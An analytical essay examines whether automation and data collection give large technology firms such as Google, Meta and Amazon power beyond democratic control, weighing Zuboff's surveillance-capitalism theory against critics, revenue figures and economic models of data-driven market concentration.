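# Automation, surveillance and data power in large technology firms, and what they mean for democratic control of AI

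## The claim and the terms it uses

In writing about technology firms, surveillance means systematically recording what people do in order to predict, influence or manage them. Automation means having machines or software do work that people did, including sorting, judging and predicting. The two often occur together, because software that handles a search, a sale or a factory shift can also keep a record of it. Critics have argued for more than a decade that such records give a few companies, especially Google and Facebook, power that voters and courts cannot check. The Harvard scholar Shoshana Zuboff gave the argument its best-known name, surveillance capitalism, meaning an economy in which companies turn records of behaviour into predictions and sell them.

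The argument now extends to artificial intelligence (AI). Some companies that build leading AI models, such as Google and Meta, grew rich on advertising. Others, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, did not start as advertising platforms, so findings about search or advertising may not hold for them.

Taken apart, the argument is a chain of five links:

1. Automating an activity produces a record of it.
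2. The records are worth enough to become a business.
3. Their value grows with scale, so a few firms end up holding them.
4. Secrecy about code and data protects that position.
5. The firms then escape public control.

Each step in the argument can be false even if the others are true. Companies might collect many records that are worth almost nothing, or the records might be valuable but held by many organisations. The conclusion could also be true for other reasons. For example, a company that owns most of the data centres a government relies on may be hard to control even if it has never sold advertising.

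### Automating and informating

Zuboff worked out the first link a decade before Google existed. Her fieldwork for *In the Age of the Smart Machine* covered eight American-run workplaces, including three pulp mills, a dental insurance claims office and the Brazilian branch of a multinational bank, according to *I wouldn't bank on IT* (1988), Management Today's review of the book. The book contrasts two things a computer does at once. A computer automates when it carries out a task in place of a person, as industrial machines had long done. It also "informates", a word Zuboff coined, when it turns the task into information that people can see, study and pass on. For example, a computer-controlled loom makes cloth as a mechanical loom does, but it also produces a log.

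In the pulp mills, operators who used to walk the floor now sat at screens while software ran the process and reported on it. At one mill, Management Today recounts, operators used the new data to replace their guesses about process costs with hard figures. At another, managers gained an overview of each operator's performance, which had the welcome effect of preventing arbitrary punishments. The data could therefore be used both to inform workers and to monitor them. Zuboff thought monitoring would probably prevail in the short term, according to the Los Angeles Times' review of *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988).

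A search engine does the same thing on a larger scale. It automates finding a relevant page, and every query leaves an entry in a log. Zuboff (2019), in *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action*, recounts that Google at first treated these logs as waste and did not store them methodically. Its engineers then found that the logs could improve search results. From 2001, after the dot-com crash and under pressure from investors, the company also used them to match advertisements to searches.

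Both examples support a modest version of the first link, that automation makes recording cheap. They do not show that anyone has to keep the record. In 2009 Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, told the public that search engines "do retain this information for some time". Zuboff calls this misdirection, because companies choose to retain data for commercial reasons and a search engine could work without doing so. On her account, a legislature can require deletion without outlawing search.

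The 1988 account was also incomplete. Zuboff blamed disappointing results on managers who feared for their authority, and Management Today fairly objected that she never considered the ordinary need to make a profit. A data log in a pulp mill shows how a record comes to exist but explains little about why an outsider would pay for it. That question is central to Zuboff's later theory of surveillance capitalism.

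### How a targeted advertisement reaches a reader

Advertising is the best-known way to turn a record of behaviour into money. Suppose that somebody opens a recipe site on a phone.

In third-party tracking, a company records a person's activity on a site or app that it doesn't own. For example, when someone opens a web page on their phone, code from other companies on that page reads an identifier on the phone and records which page the person opened and when.

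An advertising company or a data broker (a firm that trades in personal information) then builds a profile by gathering all the entries that share the identifier and inferring what sort of person they belong to. The broker Mobilewalla sorted people for advertisers into groups that included "pregnant women" and "Hispanic churchgoers", according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group.

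While the recipe page loads, software acting for the site offers the page's advertising space for sale through an exchange. An exchange is a platform, a service that connects groups of users (here, sites and advertisers) and sets the terms on which they meet. The offer, called a bid request, can contain device identifiers, an IP address, a location and a browsing history, according to *What Is Real Time Bidding* by the privacy group EPIC. The exchange broadcasts the request to potentially dozens of bidders at once, and the whole auction takes milliseconds, according to a December 2024 explainer from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

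Each bidder's software then estimates what the space is worth. In the simplest case, it multiplies the chance of a click by the value of a click. In an invented example, a click is worth $2 to a cookware shop. Without any information about the reader, the software predicts one click per 1,000 showings, so one showing is worth 0.2 cents. If the profile shows that the reader looked at frying pans yesterday, the software might predict five clicks per 1,000, making the showing worth 1 cent. The profile has added 0.8 cents. This added value is the whole economic case for tracking, and its size in real markets determines how strong the second link is.

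After the winning bidder's advertisement appears, the bidder can log whether the reader taps it and use the result to improve its next prediction. This is a small example of a data feedback loop, in which more users produce more data, the data improves the product, and the better product attracts more users.

Companies that lose an ad auction still receive the bid request. The FTC alleged that Mobilewalla collected and kept data from auctions it had lost, although the exchanges prohibited uses other than advertising. This complicates the third link, because the firm that runs an auction may have the strongest position even when dozens of other companies have copies of the personal data.

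In search advertising, by contrast, Google runs the auction inside its own system, AdWords. *Big other* (Zuboff, 2015) describes how AdWords used large amounts of data to decide which advertisers got which of 11 sponsored links on a results page. But a profile may add much less there than it does on a recipe site, because a person who searches for "frying pan" has already shown an interest in frying pans.

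### Concentration and data power

Concentration is the share of a market or resource that its few largest firms hold. The largest two firms hold 20% of a market split equally among ten firms, but 80% of a market in which four firms have 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. Economists often prefer the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds the squares of all the firms' percentage shares and so gives extra weight to big firms. The index is 1,000 for the ten equal firms, 3,650 for the four unequal ones and 10,000 for a monopoly.

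Real advertising markets can score near the top of that scale. Google's publisher ad server, the software websites use to manage their advertising space, has more than 90% of the worldwide market, according to a ruling by US judge Leonie Brinkema quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Key Excerpts Judge Rules Google Monopolized Digital Advertising Tech*. That share alone adds more than 8,100 points to the index.

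Market share alone is not evidence of its cause, however. Brinkema attributed the high barriers around Google's ad exchange to scale and to network effects, in which sites attract advertisers and advertisers attract sites. An exchange could have both without any special store of personal data. The third link specifically requires data power, the ability to gain an advantage over users, rivals or governments by holding data they cannot get.

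The rival explanations are even stronger in AI. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, names the capital needed to train and run advanced models as the most immediate source of concentration, since it pays for processors, data centres, electricity and skilled labour. Data also contributes, because a company that puts its model into its own office software or search engine can gather usage data and improve its next product. Both mechanisms favour large firms, but only the data mechanism depends on recording what people do.

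### Secrecy and the four tests of public control

A trade secret is commercially valuable information that the law protects as long as its holder keeps it secret. Secrecy about code and data can keep rivals from copying a product and the public from objecting to it. The former Google executive Douglas Edwards, whom Zuboff quotes, recalled that co-founder Larry Page opposed anything that would "reveal our technological secrets or stir the privacy pot". Page's reported objection covers both motives, but one executive's memory is thin evidence for a whole industry.

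The last link concerns democratic control, the public's ability, through law and accountable institutions, to inspect, limit, redirect or stop a use of AI. The same four tests apply to older automated systems:

- Inspect: can a regulator, a court or an independent researcher find out what the system records and what it does with the records?
- Limit: can the law forbid particular data or particular uses, and make the ban stick?
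- Redirect: can the public make the system serve other purposes or other people, for instance by ordering a firm to share data with rivals?
- Stop: can a public body end the use altogether?

In the Mobilewalla case, the FTC inspected the broker's practices and limited them by obtaining a ban on collecting auction data for anything except taking part in auctions, but the auctions themselves continued.

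Being able to inspect an AI system is different from being able to stop it. Anyone can download and examine the trained parameters of an open-weight model, but no court can recall every copy. A court could order a company to shut off a closed model that runs on the company's own servers, but outsiders see little of how that model works.

Zuboff overstates the fifth link when she writes that Google "has not been subject to any meaningful public oversight". The same article reports that German authorities discovered Street View cars were scanning private Wi-Fi networks, that 38 US states sued, and that many countries restricted the service. Google settled the American case for $7 million. This control was weak, and Zuboff makes a better point when she argues that such small fines amount to a cheap investment. She also does not think firms will inevitably escape control, since she wrote four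 years later that democracies could constrain surveillance capitalism or even outlaw it.

Marciniak gives a more usable account of when control weakens. In his terms, private firms come to govern when their contracts and technical choices set socially important conditions that the people affected can hardly negotiate. The risk to rights is greatest where a service matters to economic or social life, its provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque and no effective review exists. Opacity prevents inspection, while dependence on a supplier may deter a government from cutting it off even when the government has full legal power to do so.

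Two European Union laws recur in disputes about automation, surveillance and data power. The first, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since May 2018. It allows organisations to process personal data only on certain legal grounds, such as consent or the performance of a contract, and gives people the right to see, correct and sometimes delete the data an organisation holds about them. National authorities enforce it and can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

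The Digital Markets Act (DMA) places special duties on the largest platforms, called gatekeepers, to keep markets fair and open to challengers. Some of these duties require interoperability, which means letting rival products work with a firm's system on equal terms. The Act entered into force in 2022 and its duties began to apply in March 2024, as Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* (2026) notes. Seven companies were gatekeepers in May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission released third annual report* (2026). Novinky.cz's *Brusel označil nové gatekeepery* (2026) reported that on 8 December the Commission extended the regime to the cloud services of Amazon and Microsoft, which have six months to comply.

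### What evidence bears on which link

Workplace studies and counts of trackers on websites and apps can show that recording happens and how much, but not what the records are worth. The best evidence for the claim that a business depends on its records comes from cases in which a firm loses some of its data, by experiment or by accident, and researchers measure the effect on its predictions or revenue.

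Claims about scale are harder to test. Economic models can identify the conditions under which data would favour the largest firm, and market shares show whether a few firms lead, but even together they don't establish why those firms lead. Court findings help because judges can compel companies to produce internal documents. Court records also provide evidence about secrecy, as do licences and what companies publish or withhold about their code and training data.

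Evidence about public control has to come from particular conflicts, and has to show what a government ordered, whether the firm complied, and what changed for the people affected. Surveys of employers, users and voters can also show how far people accept surveillance and how much control they want, though people can want control for years without getting it.

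## The theory that platforms depend on surveillance

The sociologist John Bellamy Foster and the media scholar Robert McChesney wrote about "surveillance capitalism" before Zuboff did. According to Manokha in *Surveillance*, they traced the practice to American military power after the Second World War and to banks' growing collection of customer data from the 1980s. Zuboff instead said it began at Google around 2001. She also described a mechanism that begins with data left over from running a search engine and ends with companies trying to change what people do.

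### From leftover data to predictions

Zuboff argues that as long as Google used its search logs only to improve search, it had nothing left over to sell. If many people skipped the first result and clicked the fourth, for instance, engineers could correct the ranking, and the next searcher got a better page. Zuboff calls this the behavioural value reinvestment cycle.

Once the company also used the logs for advertising, it had what Zuboff calls behavioural surplus, data beyond what a firm needs to improve its product. Whether a record counts as surplus depends on how the firm uses it, and the same click can both correct a ranking and help price an advertisement. Outsiders therefore have difficulty measuring the surplus, and a company can describe almost any record as necessary for improving its service.

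Software then turns the surplus into "prediction products", estimates of what people will do now, soon or later. Businesses buy these in what Zuboff calls behavioural futures markets. In her account, users are the source of the raw material rather than the customers or the product.

"Futures market" is a loose description of what Google sells. A buyer of wheat futures takes a risk on the price of wheat. An advertiser who pays by the click takes little risk on Google's forecast, because Google charges only when somebody clicks. Google uses the forecast to choose which advertisement to show, and if the forecast is wrong, Google misses a sale. Advertisers who pay each time an advertisement is shown carry more of the risk. In both cases the advertiser is buying space or clicks, not the prediction, although the prediction makes the space more valuable.

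Zuboff's main evidence for the value of the surplus is Google's revenue growth, from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004. The timing fits, but in those years many more people also came online and Google introduced an automated auction for advertisements. Eric Schmidt credited the auction, which the economist Hal Varian had helped to develop. Zuboff prefers Larry Page's 2001 remark that if Google had a category, "it would be personal information". Neither man was giving a measurement, and the revenue figures don't show how much of the growth came from the data and how much from the auction.

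### Pressure to collect more and to change behaviour

Zuboff argues that competition then forces companies to collect more. Better predictions need more data, so a firm that stops collecting falls behind. She calls this the extraction imperative.

At some point, collecting more data is not enough, and companies look for different kinds. They extend recording from the web to cars, homes and streets, and look for more intimate signals, such as tone of voice or facial expression. One of Zuboff's examples is the Nest thermostat, which Google sells. Two University of London scholars calculated that a buyer who connected it to other devices and apps would need to review nearly a thousand contracts. A buyer who refuses Nest's terms loses updates that keep the thermostat reliable. The company collects data even though the customer has paid for the device.

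The last step is from predicting behaviour to changing it. Zuboff reasons that the surest way to predict what people will do is to make them do it. Shops and restaurants paid Niantic, a company that started inside Google, to draw players of the phone game Pokémon Go to their doors. The chief data scientist of an American drugstore chain told her, "You can make people do things with this technology", even if it worked on only 5% of them. Zuboff calls this power instrumentarian because it changes behaviour without needing violence or any interest in what people believe.

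The claim about persuasion is the weakest part of the theory. People who build persuasion systems have reasons to exaggerate how well the systems work, and paying a game company to bring in customers is not very different from paying for a billboard on a busy road. Only experiments can show how much personal data adds to persuasion. The earlier claim that companies are under pressure to collect more data also has a gap. That pressure lasts only as long as more data keeps improving their predictions, and at some point another million records may add almost nothing.

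Zuboff's emphasis has shifted. *Big Other* (2015) focused heavily on contracts that enforce themselves. For example, if a borrower misses a car payment, the lender can disable the car remotely without going to court. The 2019 article added the language of surplus and imperatives. In *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy?* (2022), Zuboff described four stages of institutional development, in which companies start by turning behaviour into a commodity and end by taking over functions of government. That paper groups Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft together as surveillance capitalist giants.

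Her main example of the final stage is from the Covid-19 pandemic. In 2020 Apple and Google decided what contact-tracing apps could do on their phones, and governments that wanted a central database of contacts had to give it up or accept an app that worked badly. This is good evidence that the two companies could overrule elected governments, and their power to do so came from controlling the phones' operating systems. But the example is poor evidence for surveillance capitalism, because the companies were insisting on less central data collection.

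### Rival accounts

Zuboff's critics mostly accept that the recording happens, and disagree about what causes it.

Manokha starts with Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that worked with Donald Trump's election team. About 270,000 Facebook users agreed to take a personality test in an app that also gave access to information about their friends, so 87 million people were affected. The company announced its closure 46 days after newspapers broke the story in March 2018. Manokha doubts that this was much of a victory, since Facebook went on collecting far more data than Cambridge Analytica ever had. The main difference was that Facebook's users had accepted its terms of service. Such acceptance is weak evidence of what people want, because terms can take hours to read. An actor hired by a consumer group needed 8 hours and 59 minutes to read all 73,198 words of the terms for Amazon's Kindle.

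Zuboff agrees that Cambridge Analytica used standard industry methods. Manokha disagrees with her about history. Companies have used market research, loyalty cards and advertising to try to steer shoppers for decades, and employers watched workers closely long before computers. Manokha thinks that platforms collect data because their owners can't make money without it, whatever Google's founders intended. I find the historical point only half convincing, because a loyalty card covers one chain of shops, while a phone can record a person's movements, reading and purchases all day.

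The critic Evgeny Morozov makes a more damaging objection in *Capitalism's New Clothes* (2019), a long review of Zuboff's book. He argues that the theory is close to circular, since it uses the needs of surveillance capitalism to explain why companies extract data, then uses that extraction as proof that surveillance capitalism exists. Ordinary capitalism would explain the same facts, because companies that want profits and fear their rivals will collect data where that pays and sell subscriptions, phones or computing power where those pay better. On this view, Google's turn to advertising in 2001 was one business decision among many, and a ban on behavioural advertising would leave most of the company's power intact.

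Nick Srnicek's *Platform Capitalism* (2017) also treats data as a raw material, but divides platforms by how they earn their money. Advertising platforms such as Facebook sell access to users. Cloud platforms such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) rent out computing power and software. Industrial platforms such as Siemens's MindSphere connect machines in factories. Product platforms turn goods into services that people rent, as Spotify does with music. Lean platforms such as Uber own very little and take a fee from each transaction. All of these platforms keep records, but for different purposes. Uber, for example, would need to know where its drivers are to send a car even if targeted advertising did not exist.

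Cory Doctorow, a writer and digital-rights campaigner, sees monopoly as the root problem. *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020) argues that Zuboff takes the advertising industry's sales talk too seriously, and that targeting mostly helps sellers find people who already want something. Showing a fridge advertisement to somebody who has just searched for fridges may produce a sale without changing anyone's mind. Doctorow thinks large platforms influence people mainly by being hard to avoid, and he blames weak antitrust enforcement for letting them buy rivals and lobby against privacy laws. His remedies are break-ups and interoperability. The data broker Mobilewalla does not fit this argument easily, because it tracked people on a large scale without a monopoly.

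The legal scholars Julie Cohen and Salomé Viljoen study the rules that make the business possible. In *Between Truth and Power* (2019), Cohen argues that contract law, trade secrecy and weak privacy law let companies treat personal data as free raw material. She finds a great deal of law, much of it favorable to the companies, in what Zuboff describes as the "lawless spaces" where Google works.

Viljoen's *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021) explains why individual consent offers so little protection. Data about one person helps a company draw conclusions about similar people. Suppose 10,000 women let a shop analyse their purchases, and the shop learns which products women tend to buy early in pregnancy. It can then guess that another customer is pregnant, even if she never agreed to this analysis. Cambridge Analytica is a cruder example, in which each person who took the personality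 test exposed the data of more than 300 others on average. Zuboff wants people to regain the right to decide what they disclose, but that right would not have helped most of the 87 million people affected.

### Where five companies get their money

A platform might depend on surveillance because it earns most of its revenue from targeted advertising, because it needs records to run its service (as Uber does), or because it would lose a lot of money if some of its records disappeared. Company accounts can test only the first of these, but they are a good place to start because Zuboff's 2022 paper puts the five largest American technology companies in the same category.

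The table's figures for Alphabet and Amazon come from their annual filings for 2025, and Microsoft's come from its annual report for the year to June 2025. Meta's figures come from Campaign Asia's *Meta hits $200 billion revenue milestone on AI-powered ad surge* (2026). Apple's figures cover the year to September 2026 and come from Evans's *Apple Q4 financials* (2026) and GadgetBond's *Apple Services reaches new all-time revenue high* (2026).

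| Company | Total revenue | Advertising | Other large sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $201.0bn | About 97% (final quarter of 2025) | Very little |
| Alphabet | $402.8bn | $294.7bn (73%) | Cloud $58.7bn; subscriptions, platforms and devices $48.0bn |
| Amazon | $716.9bn | $68.6bn (10%) | Online stores $269.3bn; services to other sellers $172.2bn; cloud about $129bn; subscriptions $49.6bn |
| Apple | $478.8bn | No separate figure; at most 26% | iPhone $254.1bn; Services $123.3bn |
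| Microsoft | $281.7bn | $13.9bn from search and news (5%) | Servers and cloud $98.4bn; Microsoft 365 for businesses $87.8bn |

Meta fits the theory best. Facebook earned 98% of its revenue from advertising in 2017, by Manokha's figures, and the share has hardly moved since. Meta (2026) warns investors about its "reliance on advertising revenue" and its dependence on data signals and on mobile operating systems it does not control. Apple and Google run those systems, so they can restrict some of the data Meta uses.

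Alphabet's dependence on advertising has changed more, falling from 86% of revenue in 2017 to 73% in 2025. Its advertising revenue roughly tripled over the same period, from $95 billion to $295 billion, so the falling share doesn't mean that Google records less data. Alphabet's profits probably depend on advertising even more than its revenue does. It reports generally lower margins on its other businesses, and in 2025 the division that includes advertising earned $139.4 billion in operating profit, ten times as much as the cloud division.

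However, advertising revenue is an imperfect measure of surveillance. About three-quarters of Google's advertising revenue comes from search and from its own services such as Gmail and Maps. Only $29.8 billion, a tenth of the total, comes from advertisements that Google places on other companies' sites and apps, where third-party tracking matters most. That business shrank slightly in 2025, and most of the money goes to the site owners. Search advertisements depend less on personal profiles, although Google also uses records of what earlier searchers clicked. At most 73% of Alphabet's revenue therefore comes from behavioural advertising, and the true figure could be far lower.

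Alphabet also paid its partners $59.9 billion in 2025. Some of this was website owners' share of advertising revenue, and some went to browser makers, phone makers and mobile carriers that send searches to Google. The payments for sending searches suggest that Google's position depends partly on its search engine being preinstalled.

The other three companies are a problem for the 2022 version of the theory. Amazon earns more from its own online stores, from services to other sellers and from cloud computing than from advertising. Advertising is still a very large business for Amazon, at a tenth of its revenue. Amazon's advertising sales grew by 22% in 2025 and were well above YouTube's $40.4 billion.

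Apple counts advertising as part of Services, along with businesses such as cloud storage and payments. Services as a whole brings in only about a quarter of Apple's revenue, while the iPhone brings in more than half. Apple also earns advertising money indirectly, because Google pays it for search traffic from Apple devices. Microsoft's figure excludes advertising on LinkedIn, but adding all of LinkedIn's $17.8 billion in revenue would raise advertising's share of Microsoft's revenue only to about 11%.

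Companies that don't depend on advertising can still keep extensive records. Amazon can use a shopper's purchases to decide which products to recommend, and it profits when the shopper buys one. This is surveillance in the ordinary sense, and customers may have good reasons to object to it. But Zuboff's theory was meant to explain the sale of predictions to others, whereas Amazon uses the data to sell goods and doesn't need to sell predictions. Srnicek's division by business model fits the companies' accounts better.

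### Whether generative AI leads to the same model

*Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (Feldman, Foulds and Pan, 2025) argues that generative AI pushes any profit-driven company towards surveillance capitalism. Larger models need more training data, so companies try to get as much as possible while paying as little as possible. Once people need AI to stay competitive at work, companies can make personal data a condition of use, and people can't easily refuse. As the models improve, people use them for more activities, which gives the models' owners access to more data.

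The paper also describes a hypothetical chatbot that helps somebody design a house and then offers to find the builders. The AI company could take a share of the payment, penalise a builder who finished late and cut off a customer who didn't pay. This arrangement resembles the self-enforcing contracts in *Big Other*, but the paper offers no data on how often AI companies do anything similar.

The argument's use of the word "data" is a weak point. Most of the text that companies used to train early chatbots came from books, articles and websites. Taking it without permission may be unfair to its writers, but a novel doesn't record its readers' behaviour. Microsoft's 2024 deal for research published by Taylor & Francis, which Feldman and colleagues cite, raised the question of who should be paid for academic work, but it didn't give Microsoft information about what any particular person might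 buy.

The premise that training data is the main limit on performance is also outdated. AI companies have since made large gains by training models on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, which requires a lot of computing power but few records of people's lives. Conversations with users fit the theory better. They can be very personal, and a company can use them to improve its models or, now that some chatbots carry advertising, to choose which advertisements to show them.

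The main objection is that customers already pay for much of this technology. Feldman and colleagues themselves describe a market in which people and companies buy metered access to models. Alphabet sells its most capable Gemini models through consumer subscriptions, and its cloud revenue grew by 36% in 2025. Amazon's *Net sales increased 20% year-over-year* (2026) reports that AWS grew by 36.7% in the second quarter of 2026 and that Amazon's AI business had passed an annual rate of $25 billion. When a bank rents a model to summarise documents, the cloud provider has a reason to protect the bank's data because the bank can switch providers.

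A company can charge for a subscription and still use the customer's records, as the thermostat example shows, and a household has much less bargaining power than a bank. AI also strengthens the older advertising business. Alphabet sells advertisers AI tools that look for likely buyers, and Amazon's advertising revenue grew by 26% in the same quarter in which AWS did so well. AI is likely to add to the demand for behavioural data at companies that already sell advertising, but the case for this is much weaker at companies that mainly sell access to models.

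### Predictions that evidence could refute

The accounts differ enough to make different predictions:

- If behavioural surplus is as valuable as Zuboff claims, a company that loses personal data should lose a large part of its advertising revenue. A loss of a few percent would suggest that the page or the search term does most of the work.
- The extraction imperative requires predictions to keep improving as a company collects more. If the gains level off early, large companies have less reason to keep collecting, and smaller rivals should be able to catch up.
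- Zuboff's claim about shaping behaviour implies that personal data makes persuasion much more effective. Doctorow's account would lead us to expect small effects, mostly on people who were already inclined to buy.
- If monopoly is the cause, companies should track people less where they face real competition. Heavy tracking by many small competitors would count against Doctorow.
- Viljoen's argument implies that a company can still predict the behaviour of people who refuse tracking, using data from those who accept it. If refusing makes the predictions about a person much worse, individual consent protects people better than she thinks.
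- If Feldman and colleagues are right, AI companies will rely more on users' personal data even as their income from subscriptions and business customers grows. They would be wrong if paid access remained the main source of revenue and companies kept little of what users typed.

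## Economic models of data and market concentration

The claim that a few firms end up holding most of the data assumes that the firm with the most users improves faster than its rivals can catch up. This is a stronger assumption than Zuboff's extraction imperative needs. Economists have modeled this data feedback loop formally. Some of the models end in monopoly and others don't, mainly because they use different assumptions about prices and about how long extra data keeps helping.

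### How quickly extra data stops helping

Suppose two search engines share a market, one with 90% of the users and the other with 10%. Each tries to predict which result a searcher wants, and its error is 1 divided by the square root of the number of relevant searches it has recorded. As a sample grows, the error in its average shrinks in the same way. *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2019) also cites some support for the rule from business data, a study by Bajari and colleagues in which Amazon's sales forecasts improved with the square root of the number of weeks of data on a product.

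| Searches recorded by both engines | Error of the larger engine | Error of the smaller engine | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.0002 |
| 1 million | 0.0011 | 0.0032 | 0.0021 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The gap between the two search engines is tiny for a common query and shrinks as both grow, but it is very large for a query that people have typed only ten times. The data advantage therefore persists mainly for rare queries, which is why they matter in the EU's order on sharing search data.

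The larger engine's error is a third of the smaller engine's in every row, so the example alone doesn't show whether the advantage matters, which depends on what users care about. Hagiu and Wright (2021), in *Is knowledge power?*, compare film recommendations, where an occasional bad guess does little harm, with driver-assistance systems, where a failure in a rare dust storm can kill somebody. A moderate amount of driving data might make such a system 90% accurate, but most of its economic value may lie in the last few percentage points of accuracy. By contrast, a smart thermostat learns a household's habits quickly. Hagiu and Wright think this helps explain why Nest, which was first in its market, now faces serious competition from ecobee and Honeywell.

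Even a small gap can grow if users are quick to leave. A firm learns partly by trying options that may turn out worse, and in the model in *Competing Bandits* (2020) this drives users away, which leaves the firm with less data to learn from. The paper is partly a reply to economists such as Hal Varian, who expect diminishing returns to weaken the feedback loop. Diminishing returns describe how a firm learns on its own, but a firm with competitors can lose the users who supply its data before it has learned enough. This can happen only if users notice the difference, however, and few people would notice a gap of 0.0002.

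### How a lead can become a monopoly

Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021), in *Competing with Big Data*, reach the most pessimistic result. They model two firms that offer a free service and earn revenue in proportion to their users, for instance from advertising. Two equally good firms split the market, and a firm whose quality is one unit ahead gets all of it. The firms take turns to invest. Raising quality by an amount *x* costs a firm

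γ*x*²/2 + α*x*(1 − *D*)

where *D* is the firm's share of users in the previous period, γ measures how hard it is to innovate, and α measures how much user data helps. The last term contains the feedback loop, because a firm with more users pays less for the same improvement.

With α = 0.4 and γ = 1, values that Prüfer and Schottmüller use in an illustration, a firm with 90% of users pays 0.009 to raise its quality by 0.1, while a firm with 10% pays 0.041, more than four times as much. The leader therefore invests more, attracts more users and increases its cost advantage. Given enough time, the market tips to one firm from almost any starting point. With these values and 30 periods, both firms can keep some users throughout only if their initial quality difference falls within a range less than 0.13 wide, out of a possible 2.

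After the market tips, neither firm has much reason to innovate, because the loser knows the leader can match any improvement at lower cost and the leader already has every user. The leader keeps collecting data, but the data's main effect now is to keep others out. An entrant with the same technology would need more than half the market right after launch, and even one with somewhat better technology could fail.

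The same advantage can spread to other markets, in what Prüfer and Schottmüller call a domino effect. They argue that the many queries about places that Google's search engine received gave Google Maps information that makers of paper maps couldn't get.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that quality can rise without limit. In the model, a firm's cost advantage comes from its share of users, however much data it already has, so a 90% share is as useful in a market of a billion searches as in a market of a thousand. The search example works differently because an error can't fall below zero. Prüfer and Schottmüller acknowledge that if quality had a ceiling, a smaller firm that kept some users could catch up as the leader neared that ceiling. Their model therefore suits markets where new problems keep appearing, as in search, where people ask about things nobody asked about last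 year.

Tipping is also less certain if quality decays quickly, because the better firm has more to lose. With α = 0.4 and γ = 1, the proof no longer applies once products lose about a tenth of their quality each period. Data sharing removes the mechanism behind tipping, because both firms then learn from every user and the last term in the cost formula disappears. But sharing doesn't always make society better off in the model, because two active firms spend money on similar research. In the numerical results, sharing makes society better off when user data is very important to innovation.

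### Learning from one user and from many

Prüfer and Schottmüller set the price at zero, so their smaller firm can win users only by improving its product. Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, let firms compete on price. In their model, an incumbent and an entrant compete for the same customers in every period. Each product has a basic value plus an extra value that grows with the number of customers the firm has already served. A firm that expects to learn a lot from today's customers is willing to sell to them below cost.

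A firm's prospects therefore depend on everything it will learn, and an entrant that starts with less data can win. Suppose an incumbent's data always adds $10 a year to the value of its product. The entrant's data adds nothing in the first year, $6 in the second and $12 in every later year, and the products are otherwise equal. If people value a dollar next year at 90 cents today, the entrant's data is worth as much as a steady $10.26 a year, so the entrant can afford to subsidise its first customers and takes the market. If people value next year's dollar at only 80 cents, the figure falls to $8.64 and the incumbent keeps the market.

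Hagiu and Wright also distinguish between learning across users and learning within a user. Google Maps learns across users, because data on one driver's delay improves the traffic forecast for everyone. A thermostat learns mostly within a user, because one household's preferred temperature is of little use to another. With the same learning curves, the same firm wins in both cases, but it earns more when it learns across users. When a thermostat adapts to its owner, she can foresee that switching will become harder, so the firm has to offer her a better price at the start.

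Within-user learning helps a firm keep its customers but gives it no advantage in winning new ones. A firm is in the strongest position when it combines both kinds of learning. Somebody who expects a search engine to adapt to her will want the one she expects other people to use, since their searches will improve it later. Everyone may then choose the incumbent because they expect everyone else to, even when they would all be better off with the entrant. Hagiu and Wright think Google probably benefits from this in search, although switching to Bing is free.

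Without that coordination problem, the firm that creates more value over time wins in their model, even if it ends up with the whole market. This reassuring result fails for across-user learning if prices are stuck at zero, because the entrant can't offer a discount in return for what it will learn, and users compare only the products' current quality. General web search is free to use, so the result fits it poorly.

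Data sharing can also weaken price competition. An entrant that expects to receive the incumbent's data soon has less reason to offer early customers large discounts, so the incumbent can charge more. Consumers lose overall only if the entrant's basic product is good enough that it would otherwise have offered large discounts, but not good enough to win without the data. This objection is much weaker for services that are already free, where there may be no discounts to lose.

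### Data that many firms can use at once

A firm may gain by keeping its data from rivals, but society loses something, because any number of firms can use the same data at the same time. Economists call this property nonrivalry. Suppose that ten makers of self-driving cars each record a million miles of driving. Sharing the records would let each car learn from ten million miles instead of one million, with no extra driving. Under the square-root rule, this would cut prediction errors by about two-thirds.

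Jones and Tonetti model an economy of many firms that make different products from labour and data, with each sale producing more data. When firms own the data, they may use their customers' records too freely and refuse to sell them to other firms, for fear that a buyer will use them to develop a better product and displace the seller. A strict legal limit on using data protects privacy, but it may do more harm than good because so much useful data goes unused. In the simulations, people are almost as well off as possible when they own their data and sell it to many firms.

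This is a good argument against hoarding data, but it doesn't explain why one firm would dominate a market, because every firm in the model is tiny. Jones and Tonetti also leave out firms that use data to charge some customers more or refuse them insurance, so broad sharing looks safer in the model than it might be in practice.

Jones and Tonetti's case for consumer ownership would fail if companies could insist on exclusive rights. They assume that people can't credibly promise to sell their data to only one firm. But they observe in *Consumers should own their data* that people already give companies exclusive rights to data in partial exchange for Gmail and Tesla cars. If a company made exclusivity a condition of service and most people accepted, legal ownership would change very little. The gains from sharing would also be small where each firm already had plenty of data, although Jones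 and Tonetti suspect that their main result would hold under diminishing returns.

### When one person's data reveals another's

Owning personal data also can't stop other people's data from revealing information about the owner, as in Viljoen's pregnancy example. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models this problem with a platform that makes take-it-or-leave-it offers to people who value their privacy differently.

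Invented figures can illustrate their two-person example. A platform would earn $100 from knowing everything about either Anna or Ben. Anna would give up her privacy for $50, but Ben wouldn't accept less than $200. If their tastes were unrelated, the platform would buy Anna's data but not Ben's. That is the best outcome, because Ben's privacy is worth more to him than his data is worth to the platform.

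Now suppose that the correlation between their tastes is 0.9. Anna's data then removes 81% of the platform's uncertainty about Ben, which is the square of the correlation. Once Anna sells, Ben has only 19% of his privacy left to protect. That is worth $38 to him, so the platform has to pay him only that much. His sale exposes Anna in the same way and reduces her price from $50 to $9.50.

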